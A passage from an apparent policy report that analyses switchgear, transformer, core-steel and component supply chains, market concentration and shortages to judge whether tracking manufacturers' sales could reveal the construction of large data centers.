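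Both systems rely on type tests, which a laboratory performs on a sample of the design. Engineers apply voltage surges that imitate lightning, run the rated current until the temperature settles, and send a full short-circuit current through the busbars for a second or more. They also check that the breaker can interrupt that current. To test protection against an internal arc, they start one inside a closed cubicle and see whether the escaping gas ignites cotton placed where a worker might stand. If the design passes, the maker can sell any number of copies, and each copy needs only simpler routine tests.

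Type tests are demanding, but much less so at medium voltage than at high voltage. A 25,000-ampere fault on the 12 kV lineups in Schneider's reference design corresponds to about 520 MVA by the three-phase power formula. The 245 kV breakers at the Pittsburg site are rated for 40,000 amperes, which corresponds to about 17,000 MVA. Switchgear with the same current rating at 38 kV would need only about 2,600 MVA. Far fewer laboratories can test at around 17,000 MVA, and they often have to imitate the fault with special circuits instead of supplying its full power.

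A panel builder is a workshop that assembles switchboards, often for customers nearby. It can avoid most of the design and testing work by licensing another company's design. Under a typical license, the design's owner provides drawings, training and critical parts, and lets the panel builder rely on the owner's type-test certificates as long as the finished cubicle matches the tested design. The panel builder supplies the labor and some of the steelwork, performs the routine tests and sells the switchgear.

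Licensing adds assembly capacity but not fully independent makers. A panel builder that depends on Siemens or ABB for breakers cannot replace that company if it refuses to supply them. Counting every panel builder as a separate alternative would therefore overstate the support for premise 2. A monitor would still have to follow the panel builders as well as the licensors, because a licensor, like any maker that sells to an integrator, may not know where the finished switchboards went.

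The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5755* (2010) concerned Schneider's purchase of the medium-voltage business of Areva, another French company. The customers and competitors who gave evidence did not think it was easy to enter the market, citing the high investment, the know-how and experience required, and the number of existing competitors. But many of them pointed to recent entrants, including ZPUE from Poland, Efacec from Portugal and Matelec from Lebanon. Some expected Korean and Chinese makers to enter the European market within three years.

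Most of these entrants were established electrical companies that expanded into a new product or region. This kind of entry matters for monitoring because such a company already has a factory and a tested design. A new maker would probably take too long to help a buyer who needed switchgear next year.

### Market shares, by region and product

MarketsandMarkets estimates that the five largest firms hold about 20 to 35% of the switchgear market. Even if one firm held all 35%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index could not exceed about 1,225, far below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But the estimate covers low-, medium- and high-voltage switchgear for all customers. Much of the rest of the market could be low-voltage boards from small local firms that could not make a 38 kV lineup.

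The Schneider–Areva decision has better evidence on medium voltage, though its figures date from 2008. It gives market shares by value for the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the European Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Commission published the shares as ranges to protect business secrets. The Commission separated primary distribution equipment, used where high voltage becomes medium voltage, from secondary equipment, used where medium voltage becomes low. In a data center, the main lineups resemble primary equipment, and the small switchboards at the distribution transformers resemble secondary equipment.

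The table counts Schneider and Areva's business as one firm. The lowest possible index assumes that the rest of the market is split among very many tiny firms. The highest assumes that the smaller makers have the largest shares the published ranges allow.

| Market in 2008 | Combined share of Schneider–Areva, ABB and Siemens | Possible index |
|---|---|---|
| All medium-voltage products, EEA | 40–55% | 700–1,450 |
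| Primary switchgear, EEA | 70–80% | 1,700–2,750 |
| Secondary switchgear, EEA | 50–80% | 1,200–2,800 |
| All primary distribution products, worldwide | 25–50% | 250–1,200 |

These figures are less favorable to premise 2 than the 20 to 35% estimate. In Europe, three firms sold most of the primary switchgear, which a large site needs where power enters the site. The merging companies estimated these shares themselves and had a reason to make the market look competitive. For medium-voltage breakers sold separately, ABB had 50 to 60%.

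Worldwide, the market was much less concentrated, because the leading firms differed between regions. The Commission named Tavrida, GE, Eaton, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, Powell and China's XD Group among the other makers of primary equipment. The worldwide figure applies to a buyer who can import from anywhere, but a buyer limited to European suppliers would face concentration closer to the European figure.

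The market has changed since 2008, partly through mergers between firms with different strengths. When Eaton bought Cooper Industries, another maker of electrical equipment, the European Commission noted that Cooper focused on the upper end of the medium-voltage range and the lower end of low voltage. When ABB bought General Electric's Industrial Solutions division, ABB was stronger in Europe and the division was stronger in the United States, according to Evertiq's *Commission clears acquisition of General Electric Industrial Solutions by ABB*. A merger between firms that are strong in different regions may barely change concentration in either one, but it leaves an international monitor with one fewer company to persuade.

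The Commission approved the Schneider–Areva deal because it expected enough competitors to remain. It was assessing whether ordinary customers would face higher prices, whereas a monitor has to know whether one determined customer could find a supplier that doesn't report. A small maker that has no effect on prices could still meet that customer's needs, so premise 2 can hold even in a concentrated market.

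The size of the world market makes this easier. MarketsandMarkets expects switchgear sales of about $110 billion in 2026. If medium voltage is a third of that and the monitor has records for 95% of it, the other makers would still sell about $1.8 billion of medium-voltage switchgear a year, 13 times the value of LS Electric's $138.5 million contract with Bloom. An order like Powell's $400 million one would be more than a fifth of their annual sales, so they would find it much harder to fill. The one-third and 95% shares are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that the other makers could all meet the buyer's specification.

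### Framework agreements between operators and vendors

Data-center purchases may be concentrated among far fewer vendors than purchases in the general market. The largest data-center operators repeat the same design at many sites, so they want the same switchgear at each one. Now that equipment is scarce, some operators also reserve factory capacity years ahead, and only large vendors can offer that in quantity.

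The clearest example for medium voltage is an agreement between Siemens and Compass Datacenters, a developer that builds campuses for large technology companies. World Oil's *Siemens, Compass sign multi-year agreement for custom integrated data delivery unit* (2024) reports that Siemens guaranteed up to 1,500 units over five years. Each unit is a skid, a steel frame that arrives with medium-voltage switchgear and a transformer installed. If the transformers are about 3 MVA, 100 MW of data centers would need 44 of them, so 1,500 units could supply about 3.4 gigawatts. The skid uses a standard Siemens gas-insulated switchgear product, and Siemens says the two companies invested jointly in the capacity to produce it.

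Compass also has a $3 billion multi-year agreement with Schneider for prefabricated data-center modules, as Refrigeration and Aircon's *companies expand partnership with multi year data centre technology agreement* reports. Compass has large contracts with both Siemens and Schneider, two of the world's leading switchgear makers, although these may cover different parts of its sites. If Compass stopped buying from Siemens, Schneider could probably supply medium-voltage equipment instead.

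Schneider has signed similar agreements with other operators, but they are weaker evidence about medium-voltage switchgear. Switch (2025), an American data-center company, announced a $1.9 billion agreement for prefabricated power modules and chillers. Digital Realty, which leases data-center space, signed one for $373 million that includes low-voltage switchgear from a dedicated production line. The announcement of that agreement (Schneider Electric, 2025) also refers to the flexibility needed for a "multi-vendor environment to mitigate risk", so even a customer with a dedicated production line wants to be able to buy from other suppliers.

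Neither MarketsandMarkets nor the Commission gives separate shares for data centers, and these contracts are too few to estimate them. The contracts do suggest how each operator's purchases can be more concentrated than the industry's as a whole. An operator that splits its orders evenly between two vendors has an index of 5,000. If six operators of equal size each did this with a different pair from the same four vendors, their combined index would be 2,500. That is still highly concentrated, but each operator would have two alternative vendors that already served its competitors.

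If purchases are this concentrated and nobody is trying to hide, the records of a handful of vendors might show most of the large data centers under construction in North America. A framework agreement doesn't necessarily reveal the sites, however, because the operator may reserve production before deciding where to build, so the monitor would need the later delivery orders. Compass's agreement averages 300 skids a year, so an order of 44 for one 100 MW site would not stand out by its size, and only the address would show that the site was new.

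### What a buyer could use instead

The objection from framework agreements is mostly about what operators prefer, while Premise 2 is about what they could buy if they couldn't use their usual vendors or wanted to avoid them.

Buyers can most easily switch to another supplier they have already approved. In the Schneider–Areva case, buyers of medium-voltage equipment used two or three suppliers on average and usually approved more than they gave contracts to, so switching between approved suppliers cost them little. Many of those buyers were utilities. Large industrial customers chose suppliers project by project, and the merging companies argued that this made switching easy for them too.

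Buyers can also turn to a maker they have never used, but this takes longer. LS Holdings, LS Electric's parent company, describes the vetting of data-center suppliers as extremely strict. It has an interest in making its own success look difficult, but operators have good reasons to be careful. A failure in a main lineup can disconnect several buildings at once, and an unfamiliar relay or breaker is easier to set incorrectly. Still, LS Electric's Tennessee client went from first orders to a large contract in about a year. A government with a secret project might accept more risk to save time, or use more redundancy to make up for equipment it trusted less.

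Switching between IEC and ANSI equipment requires more design changes. The two systems have different voltage classes. A common American distribution voltage, 13.8 kV, is too high for IEC switchgear in the 12 kV class but within the limit of the 17.5 kV class. American metal-clad switchgear must have a withdrawable breaker and grounded steel barriers between its main compartments, while the IEC standard lets the buyer choose between several levels of separation. The cubicles also differ in size and connections, which makes extending an existing lineup with a cubicle from the other system awkward. At a new site, the designer can use one system throughout.

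The bigger obstacle in the United States is often certification. Local inspectors and insurers commonly expect equipment to carry the mark of a recognized testing organization such as UL, and a maker with only IEC certificates may have to repeat tests. Foreign companies can get certified. Financial News' *Global AI Company Power Distribution Solution, Handled by LS Electric* (2025) shows a UL-certified switchboard that LS Electric makes for data centers. But a maker that hasn't started the process can't help a buyer whose deadline is a few months away. An ordinary American developer can therefore realistically choose only among makers that already sell certified equipment in the United States, a much smaller group than all makers worldwide.

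Shortages could narrow the choice further, although their effect on data centers is disputed. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, respond to reports that dependence on Chinese electrical parts would delay or cancel half of the year's new American capacity. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-center forecasts. Over six months, the firm's forecast of what the largest operators would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased data centers in North America changed by less than 5%. Those operators must be getting enough equipment, at least for projects already well advanced.

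Less experienced buyers have more trouble. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a site in New Jersey where late deliveries from a few suppliers delayed the first phase by two months. They don't say which equipment was late. Such a delay would frustrate a commercial developer with a tenant waiting, but it would probably not stop a government that wanted to keep a site out of the monitor's records.

Premise 2 is strongest for a buyer in China, where several domestic companies make medium-voltage switchgear to standards based on the IEC's. Such a buyer could equip even a very large site without ordering from Schneider, ABB, Siemens or Eaton, so records from those four would be of little use unless Chinese makers also reported. The premise is weaker for an American buyer who wants certified equipment within a year, and weakest if that buyer needs enough for a gigawatt while the specialists are fully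 booked. If the US government required reports from every maker and importer of certified medium-voltage switchgear, that buyer could have few suppliers whose sales went unreported.

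## Who makes distribution transformers

Most distribution transformers are far too small for a data center. The most common kind hangs on a utility pole and serves a few houses. *What Is Driving the Demand for Distribution Transformers?* (Meehan, 2024) reports an estimate by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that the country has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers in service. About 80% of them are rated at 10 to 50 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, a thousandth of an MVA), whereas a large data center uses units of about 3,000 kVA. Overall counts of makers and units therefore mostly describe the market for small utility transformers. Testing premise 2 requires identifying the firms that make the larger units.

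Data centers choose mainly from padmounted, substation-type and dry-type transformers. A padmounted transformer stands outdoors on a concrete slab, with its live parts inside a locked steel cabinet. A substation-type transformer has terminals on its side walls that bolt directly to switchgear to form a unit substation. Both are usually liquid-filled. At the sizes data centers use, all three kinds are three-phase, unlike most pole-top transformers.

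Killian McKenna, a researcher at the laboratory, expects data centers to need mainly dry-type units. He may partly mean the much smaller transformers inside power distribution units. In a public briefing transcribed in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* (2026), he describes the smaller transformers as a second stage of voltage reduction, after the transformers that take in medium voltage.

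A 3 MVA transformer is near the upper end of the standard range. At 480 volts it delivers about 3,600 amperes, and energy losses in the leads and connections grow quickly at such currents. Several makers raised this problem in comments on the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024), a rule that tightens efficiency standards. Howard, an American manufacturer, reported difficulty meeting even the existing standard above 3,000 amperes. The industry's trade association put the limit at 4,000 amperes for liquid-filled units. The department decided that high-current transformers did not need a weaker standard, so the difficulty probably has more to do with cost than feasibility. Still, a firm that makes only pole-top transformers could not quickly switch to 3 MVA units.

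### Makers and shares in the United States

The department found 36 companies that sell distribution transformers in the United States. At least two of them put their own label on another firm's product, which leaves at most 34 makers. Each type of transformer has a different group of leading firms.

| Type | Share of all units sold | Number of makers that supply over 80% of the type | Where factories build most of them |
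|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled | over 80% | 7 | United States |
| Low-voltage dry-type | about 16% | 11 | Canada and Mexico |
| Medium-voltage dry-type | under 1% | 8 | United States |

If the seven leading makers of liquid-filled transformers had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be a little over 900, which is low. Unequal shares would raise it, but the department does not publish the actual shares. The count also covers transformers of different sizes, so a firm could be among the seven because it sells huge numbers of pole-top transformers, without making anything that a data center could use. The figures for medium-voltage dry-type units are more relevant. Two of the eight leading makers of those are small businesses with fewer than 800 employees, so a firm evidently doesn't have to be very large to make them.

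Several companies clearly make transformers in suitable sizes. WEG, a Brazilian group, builds three-phase padmounted transformers from 45 to 5,000 kVA at one factory in Missouri and larger ones at another. Prolec GE, based in Monterrey, Mexico, makes liquid-filled transformers in the United States, Mexico and Brazil, from 5 kVA up to the largest power transformers. Eaton is adding a third plant for three-phase transformers, according to EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. Schneider makes both dry-type and liquid-filled units, as does Hitachi Energy, which took over ABB's transformer business in 2020. ERMCO and Central Moloney are American firms that mainly supply utilities, so they are alternatives only if they make units of about 3 MVA.

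The larger transformers are fairly interchangeable between makers. Eaton told the U.S. Department of Energy that about 97% of its three-phase units have a standard output voltage of either 208 or 480 volts. None of its units at 2,000 kVA and above had a 208-volt output. A factory that already makes a 2,500 kVA transformer for shopping centers could therefore offer much the same product to a data center.

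This also makes a data-center order hard to recognize from the design alone. The department considered a separate legal class for data-center transformers, meaning low-voltage dry-type units, but decided against it in 2013, partly because a maker could cheaply build an ordinary transformer to fit the definition. When it later asked the industry for physical features that would distinguish the two, it received none. A monitor would have to rely on the order's quantity, customer and address instead.

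An American monitor could get a partial list of firms to ask from the U.S. Department of Energy's public database of efficiency certifications. Makers must certify that the distribution transformers they sell in the United States meet the department's efficiency standards. The database lists models but not orders, so it doesn't show who bought them. The department currently defines a distribution transformer as having a capacity of at most 2,500 kVA, which excludes the 3 MVA units discussed here. The 2024 rule extends at least some classes to 5,000 kVA from April 2029, though in June 2026 the department asked for comments on how the rule affects supply and costs.

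### Makers in other countries

Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske estimate in *Transformer troubles*, an analysis from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, that imports supply about half of the distribution transformers Americans buy. According to the efficiency rule published in 2024, however, most liquid-filled units came from American factories. Imports may have grown since then, or the two estimates may count different things.

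Mexico matters most to an American monitor, because Prolec GE has its headquarters there and many other firms use Mexican factories to supply the United States. South Korean makers are also expanding in the American market. LS Electric's order for the Pennsylvania data center, for example, includes distribution transformers as well as switchgear. Both countries trade heavily with the United States, so their governments might agree to help collect records.

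Chinese firms include TBEA, which makes transformers of almost every size, and Jinpan, which specializes in dry-type units. Indian makers include CG Power and Voltamp. Both countries also have many smaller manufacturers, because their grids need huge numbers of distribution transformers. As with switchgear, a buyer in China could probably equip even a gigawatt site from domestic factories.

### What a new factory needs

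To make a distribution transformer, workers build a core from thin sheets of electrical steel and wind copper or aluminum coils to go around it. They dry the assembly in an oven, put it in a tank, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer. Smaller firms can buy cores instead of making them, and the U.S. Department of Energy found no small American maker of liquid-filled transformers that produces its own cores. Far fewer companies supply the electrical steel used in the cores.

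A factory for main power transformers follows similar steps on a much larger scale. It needs cranes that can lift a hundred tonnes or more, bigger ovens, a high-voltage test hall, and engineers to design each unit for its site. Customers also usually want to see a record of reliable service before they buy.

POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, an article in a trade magazine, lists recent investments in American factories for both kinds of transformer.

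| Company | Product | Location | Investment | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Moloney | Distribution transformers | Florida | $50 million | not stated |
| ERMCO | Distribution transformers | Tennessee and Wisconsin | over $70 million | not stated |
| Eaton | Three-phase transformers | South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 |
| Siemens Energy | Large power transformers | North Carolina | $150 million | early 2027 |
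| Hitachi Energy | Large power transformers | Virginia | $457 million | 2028 |

Plants for distribution and high-voltage transformers differ less in cost than one might expect. Eaton is spending more than twice as much on its plant as Siemens Energy, presumably because it plans to make far more transformers, but a company can start with a modest distribution plant for $50 million. The time required is also similar. Eaton announced its plant in early 2025 and has allowed about two years, while Siemens Energy announced its plant in early 2024 and has allowed about three. The high-voltage market is harder to enter mainly because of the expertise and reputation it requires.

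Expansion takes skilled workers as well as money, and Thomas and colleagues report that manufacturers blame a shortage of these workers for their failure to keep up with demand. Manufacturers also worry that the boom will end before a new factory has paid for itself. As with switchgear, buyers who need transformers quickly have to rely on existing makers that add a larger size or start selling in a new country.

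### Shortages and waiting times

The shortage in the United States affects large and small units differently. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives separate deficit figures for three types of distribution transformer, measured as the percentage by which annual demand exceeds available supply.

| Type | Growth in demand, 2019–2025 | Deficit in 2025 | Units short in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
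|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole-top | 35% | 4% | 43,858 | surplus of 7,915 |
| Single-phase padmounted | 44% | 8% | 51,670 | 32,971 short |
| Three-phase padmounted | 69% | 13% | 27,546 | 43,731 short |

Three-phase padmounted transformers, the type that data centers buy, are the only type whose shortage is forecast to worsen. Wood Mackenzie expects industrial demand for them to keep growing faster than supply, despite the new factories. Other Wood Mackenzie analyses put the deficit for all distribution transformers at 6 or 10%, but these figures don't show this difference because small units dominate the total.

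Average waiting times can mislead in the same way. EE Power reports that distribution transformers took about 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down from more than 100 at the peak in 2023. But three-phase padmounted transformers averaged 46 weeks that quarter, up from 30 the quarter before, according to Wood Mackenzie. Single-phase padmounted units took 24 weeks. Main power transformers took much longer, about two and a half years.

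Supply has shown signs of improvement since then. In March 2026, Carlos Gaytan of Prolec GE said at a U.S. Department of Energy webinar that waiting times for distribution transformers had "normalized" over several months, though some components were still slow to arrive. At the same event, Assistant Secretary Katie Jereza cited a wait of one to two years or longer, but that was for 2024. Gaytan did not give separate figures for three-phase units, so the recovery may be mostly in smaller units.

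The 2025 figures also give a rough estimate of how many suitable transformers are available in the US each year. If a shortfall of 27,546 three-phase padmounted units is 13% of supply, supply is about 210,000 (27,546 ÷ 0.13). Howard told the department that 4.8% of its three-phase units carry more than 2,000 amperes, and the department expects most of these to be 2,000 or 2,500 kVA. If other makers sell a similar mix, US buyers can get about 10,000 transformers of roughly the right size each year. (The earlier example of spare capacity assumed 10,000 for the whole world, which now looks too low.) The 44 units for a 100 MW site would be 0.4% of this supply, and the 440 for a gigawatt site would be 4.4%.

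This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It leaves out dry-type and substation-type transformers, and Howard's mix may not be typical. But even at 5,000 units a year, a 100 MW site would take less than 1% of them.

### Chinese "high-power" transformers

Chinese makers seem to have benefited from the American shortage. The United States imported fewer than 1,500 "high-power" transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

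These figures have different implications for supplier-based monitoring depending on the size of the transformers. If they are distribution transformers, the rapid growth supports premise 2, because it would mean American buyers can find new makers within a few years. If they are main power transformers, the growth weakens premise 3, that buyers have no adequate alternatives at high voltage.

Tom's Hardware does not define "high-power", but it mentions waits of up to five years for high-power transformers, which would fit only very large units. The import count may come from a different category. Customs codes divide liquid-filled transformers into three groups: up to 650 kVA, 650 to 10,000 kVA, and above 10,000 kVA. The middle group would include almost any liquid-filled distribution transformer that a data center might buy, along with many for factories and solar farms.

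A rough calculation suggests that the count includes smaller units. Wood Mackenzie's deficits for power, substation and generator transformers imply a total American supply of roughly 34,000 a year. If 80% are imported, as Thomas and colleagues estimate for power transformers, about 27,000 come from abroad. China's total of more than 8,000 in ten months is equivalent to at least 9,600 a year, which would be over a third of those imports. Yet the article names Canada, Mexico and South Korea as the biggest suppliers of high-power transformers, and they can't each have supplied more than a third too. The ranking could be by value, which would remove the conflict.

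Most of the Chinese transformers also can't be 3 MVA units for data centers. At 44 units per 100 MW, 8,000 such units would be enough for about 18 gigawatts, but the same article expects American data centers to add only about 12 gigawatts in all of 2026, using transformers from every country. Many must be smaller or have gone to other customers.

The size range is unknown, so the increase doesn't show how many Chinese makers could supply an American data center. It is also uncertain whether the increase will last. Tariffs have raised the price of Chinese transformers, and a US law now restricts Chinese equipment in projects that claim federal clean-energy tax credits. A developer who doesn't need the credits could still buy Chinese transformers.

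### Early orders and brokers

A shortage can help a monitor by making buyers commit earlier. Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, describes buyers who promise to purchase transformers years in advance. They give only basic details at first, such as voltage and capacity, and confirm the exact design about 16 weeks before production begins. A reservation may also require a deposit, which leaves a payment record. If makers reported these reservations, a monitor could learn of a large project well before its owner received the equipment. As with Compass's agreement with Siemens, though, it might not learn the site until later.

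Makers with full order books can also choose their customers. Schwartz writes that they have become selective and give better service to buyers with whom they regularly share plans. A maker probably knows more about these buyers than about those who simply send in orders. But data center developers are attractive even as new customers because they want many identical units. WEG's representative said in the department's webinar that repeating a design makes a factory more productive because workers spend less time changing over the machines.

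Shortages bring in makers that a monitor may not know. Schwartz describes American utilities turning to foreign suppliers when domestic firms could not deliver enough pole-top transformers. Once a foreign maker has approval and a local sales office, buyers can still use it after the shortage ends. New factories also last much longer than a temporary increase in demand.

Brokers also gain business. A broker finds a factory with room in its schedule and arranges the sale, so the factory may know the broker better than it knows the final customer. Patrick Tarver, who owns the brokerage Bolt Electrical, told POWER that there is no transformer shortage. He claims that he and others can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. In his view, utilities wait longer because their lists of approved vendors exclude other suppliers.

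Tarver has an obvious interest in saying this, and POWER notes that his claim is hard to verify. It also concerns larger transformers than those used for distribution in a data center. But his explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a flexible buyer could get transformers sooner than published waiting times suggest. A government with a secret project could be such a buyer, since it could ignore a utility's vendor list.

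Using a broker would add little to the cost of a data center. Tarver charges 12 to 15% on top of the factory price, and Tom's Hardware puts electrical infrastructure at less than 10% of the total cost. Even if the owner paid a 15% markup on all of its electrical equipment, the total would rise by less than 1.5%.

A purchase made through a broker may still be traceable. Tarver stays involved through the warranty period, so he would presumably know who has the transformer. A law could require brokers as well as makers to report. But a brokerage needs no factory and can be very small, so a monitor could easily miss one or find that it had closed.

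Distributors and resale cause a similar problem. Patrick Gorman of Wesco, a large distributor, suggested in the webinar that utilities could share stocks of standard transformers. Such stocks would add to the spare supply that the monitor can't see. A developer whose project falls through might also sell transformers it has received. The maker's record would still show the original customer and address, and only the seller would know the new ones.

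How these effects balance depends on the size of the site. Suppose the seven largest makers report to the monitor and supply 80% of the 10,000 suitable units that reach the American market each year. If a tenth of the other makers' 2,000 units is uncommitted or available at a higher price, a buyer could get 200 transformers without ordering from a reporting maker. That would be enough for four 100 MW sites, but less than half of what a gigawatt site needs. Under the same assumption, reporting makers would have to supply about 96% of the market before a 100 MW site had to buy from one of them, compared with 56% for a gigawatt site.

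Premise 2 is therefore strong for a 100 MW site, even in the United States during a shortage. A buyer who needs transformers for a gigawatt site within a year would probably have to order from at least one major American supplier, or find brokers and importers who could deliver hundreds of units. If the shortage ends and the new factories keep running, this buyer will have more alternatives too.

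## Components, integrators and software that many makers share

A market with many manufacturers can still depend on a few suppliers or integrators. If every transformer factory bought its steel from the same few mills, or if the same few companies assembled the power equipment for every large operator, a monitor could track those firms instead of dozens of manufacturers. Premise 2 covers only finished equipment, so it doesn't rule out this kind of concentration.

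A shared supplier is useful to a monitor only if buyers can't easily avoid it and its records show that the customer is a data center. Few suppliers meet both conditions. There are few steel mills, but they know little about the final customer. The companies that assemble power modules know the customer well but are easier to replace.

### Core steel

Nearly every transformer has a core of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystal grains are aligned so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. The current reverses the core's magnetism 100 or 120 times a second, losing a little energy as heat each time. Buyers compare grades of the steel by this core loss, measured in watts per kilogram. The steel accounts for about a quarter of the cost of making a transformer, according to a survey of 87 American companies in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Effect of Imports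 of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2020).

The process takes dedicated equipment and tight control at every step, so few steelmakers attempt it. EUROFER, the European steel association, counts only about 20 mills worldwide, including four in the EU, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER welcomes extension of definitive AD duties on imports of GOES*. Some of these mills share an owner. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/58* (2022), which extended duties on cheap imports, names Thyssenkrupp in Germany and France, Stalprodukt in Poland, Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, Baowu in China and NLMK in Russia. POSCO is a producer in South Korea, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only one in the United States. Companies interviewed by the U.S. Department of Energy estimated that Cleveland-Cliffs met about 20% of American demand in 2022. It is now spending $200 million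 to expand production at its plant in Butler, Pennsylvania, with $75 million from the department.

Trade in the steel is concentrated too. In September 2026 the European Commission introduced temporary import quotas, set from average imports over the previous three years. Based on the tonnages in SteelOrbis' *EU imposes provisional safeguard measures on GOES imports* (2026), China has 48% of the total quota, Japan 36% (from two companies) and South Korea about 7%.

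So core steel is more concentrated than distribution transformers, which up to 34 companies make for the United States alone. But even when there are few producers, they may not all report. For its 2022 decision, the Commission asked steelmakers in five countries for data on their costs and sales. Only Baowu and Nippon Steel returned the full questionnaire, and the Commission rejected Baowu's labor figures. JFE and NLMK gave partial answers. No American or South Korean producer took part, even though the Commission could then base its decision on other information. A monitor would probably need laws in several countries to get customer lists from these firms.

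Complete reports from every mill would still reveal very little about data centers. Mills sell most of their core steel to companies that cut it into thin sheets, called laminations, or build whole cores. In 2019, the American companies in the Commerce Department's survey bought about 88% of their laminations from abroad, mostly from Canada and Mexico. Neither country makes core steel, and both get it mainly from Japan. A Japanese mill might therefore sell a coil to a core maker in Mexico, which supplies a transformer factory in Wisconsin, which sells to an electrical contractor in Texas. The mill's records would show only the sale to the core maker. A coil of steel has no voltage or power rating, and a core maker can cut it for pole-top transformers as easily as for data center transformers.

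The same survey asked companies whether their products ended up in US defense systems or installations, directly or indirectly. Most could not answer specifically because nearly all their defense sales were indirect. Many of these companies made finished transformers, which put them much closer to the final user than a steel mill is. A manufacturer that deals with the customer knows where its products go. Virginia Transformer, for example, has announced orders from major data-center companies for delivery to Arizona, Ohio, Texas and South Carolina.

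The quantities of steel are also too small to stand out. If the core of a 3 MVA transformer weighs about three tonnes, the 44 units for a 100 MW site need 132 tonnes. The EU imported 191,056 tonnes in the year to June 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *EU initiates safeguard investigation into electrical sheet imports* (2026). The 100 MW site would need 0.07% of that amount and a gigawatt site 0.7%. The steel is not scarce in Europe either. *EU to impose provisional safeguards to protect electrical steel from imports* (Blenkinsop and Steitz, 2026) reports that Thyssenkrupp temporarily stopped production last year because rivals were selling their excess capacity in Europe, at discounts that sources put at 25%. High-quality grades may be harder to find, but a transformer maker that lost one steel supplier could probably find another.

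Some distribution transformers use amorphous steel instead. Its makers cool the molten alloy so fast that crystals cannot form, which produces a very thin ribbon with even lower losses. Only a few companies make it in quantity, including Metglas in South Carolina and several firms in China. But a data center can almost always use a transformer with a grain-oriented core, so tracking every sale of amorphous ribbon would still miss most of the transformers.

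Europe's new trade measures may produce a more useful record as a side effect. They cover cores inside imported transformers, which the European Commission's *Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel* (2026) describes as a novelty. Importers have to pay €1,140 per tonne of core, so they presumably have to tell customs what the core weighs. A monitor could use the weight to estimate the transformer's capacity and exclude pole-top units. But the monitor still couldn't tell whether a transformer was for a data center or a factory, and the records would omit transformers made in the EU because the duty doesn't apply to them. The measures expire in February 2027 unless the EU replaces them.

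Steel purchases could also serve as a check on transformer makers, just as nuclear inspectors compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it. A factory that bought far more steel than its reported transformers could contain might be hiding some of its output. But the check would be crude. If a factory uses 10,000 tonnes of steel a year and the monitor can estimate scrap only to within 5% of that amount, the uncertainty is 500 tonnes, enough for 167 large distribution transformers or nearly four 100 MW sites.

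### Vacuum interrupters and relays

Most medium-voltage breakers stop the current inside a vacuum interrupter, a sealed ceramic bottle with two metal contacts. When the contacts separate, metal vapor carries an arc between them. The arc goes out when the alternating current next falls to zero, which happens twice in every cycle. The vapor condenses, leaving almost nothing to conduct, so the current can't start again. A three-phase breaker needs three of these bottles.

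The five largest makers of vacuum interrupters had about 46% of the world market in 2025, according to the *Global Vacuum Interrupter Market Research Report 2026* (2026). MarketsandMarkets gives a lower share, 20 to 35%, for the five largest switchgear companies, although both figures are commercial estimates and the switchgear figure covers all voltages. Buyers still have many alternatives. The *Global Vacuum Interrupter Market Research Report, Competitive, Technology and Forecast Analysis 2025-2032* names 18 major manufacturers, about half of them Chinese, so a switchgear maker in China could buy all the interrupters for its breakers from domestic suppliers.

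Many of the leading interrupter makers, including ABB, Siemens, Eaton, Mitsubishi Electric and LS Electric, also make switchgear. ABB sells interrupters to other equipment manufacturers, so some smaller switchgear companies depend on a competitor for the central part of their product. These sales could help a monitor identify switchgear makers, because a company that buys thousands of interrupters a year must be building breakers. The resulting list would be incomplete without sales by Chinese interrupter suppliers.

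The sales records are much less useful for finding a particular site. If all 108 connections on the transfer switchboards in Schneider's reference design had vacuum breakers, those boards would need 324 interrupters. ABB's factory in Germany had made seven million interrupters by autumn 2020 for power utilities, railways, arc furnaces, industrial plants and other users. An interrupter maker usually knows which breaker factory bought its product but knows little about where the breaker went. Inspectors could use serial numbers to trace parts back through the supply chain only after they had found a suspicious site.

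A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals the breaker to open when either goes outside set limits. ABB, Siemens, Schneider and GE Vernova all make relays, as do specialists such as Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories in the United States and NR Electric in China. The supply of relays is therefore about as varied as that of switchgear, and many of the same companies make both.

Once an engineer has set up a relay, its settings reveal details of the site, including the ratings of the transformers it protects, the fault currents and often a name for each circuit. But the settings usually stay with the owner and whoever commissioned the switchgear. The relay maker sees them only if it commissioned the switchgear itself or if the customer sends the file when asking for help. Relays are also small enough for a distributor to keep in stock.

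### Integrators and prefabricated modules

Integrators know much more about the data center. To design a power module, an integrator needs the site's voltage, load, layout and amount of spare equipment. It also needs the address, because the module has to be delivered and connected there. Its project file can therefore list the transformers, switchgear, breakers and batteries that would otherwise appear in several manufacturers' records. A monitor who saw that file would not have to guess which small orders belonged to the same site.

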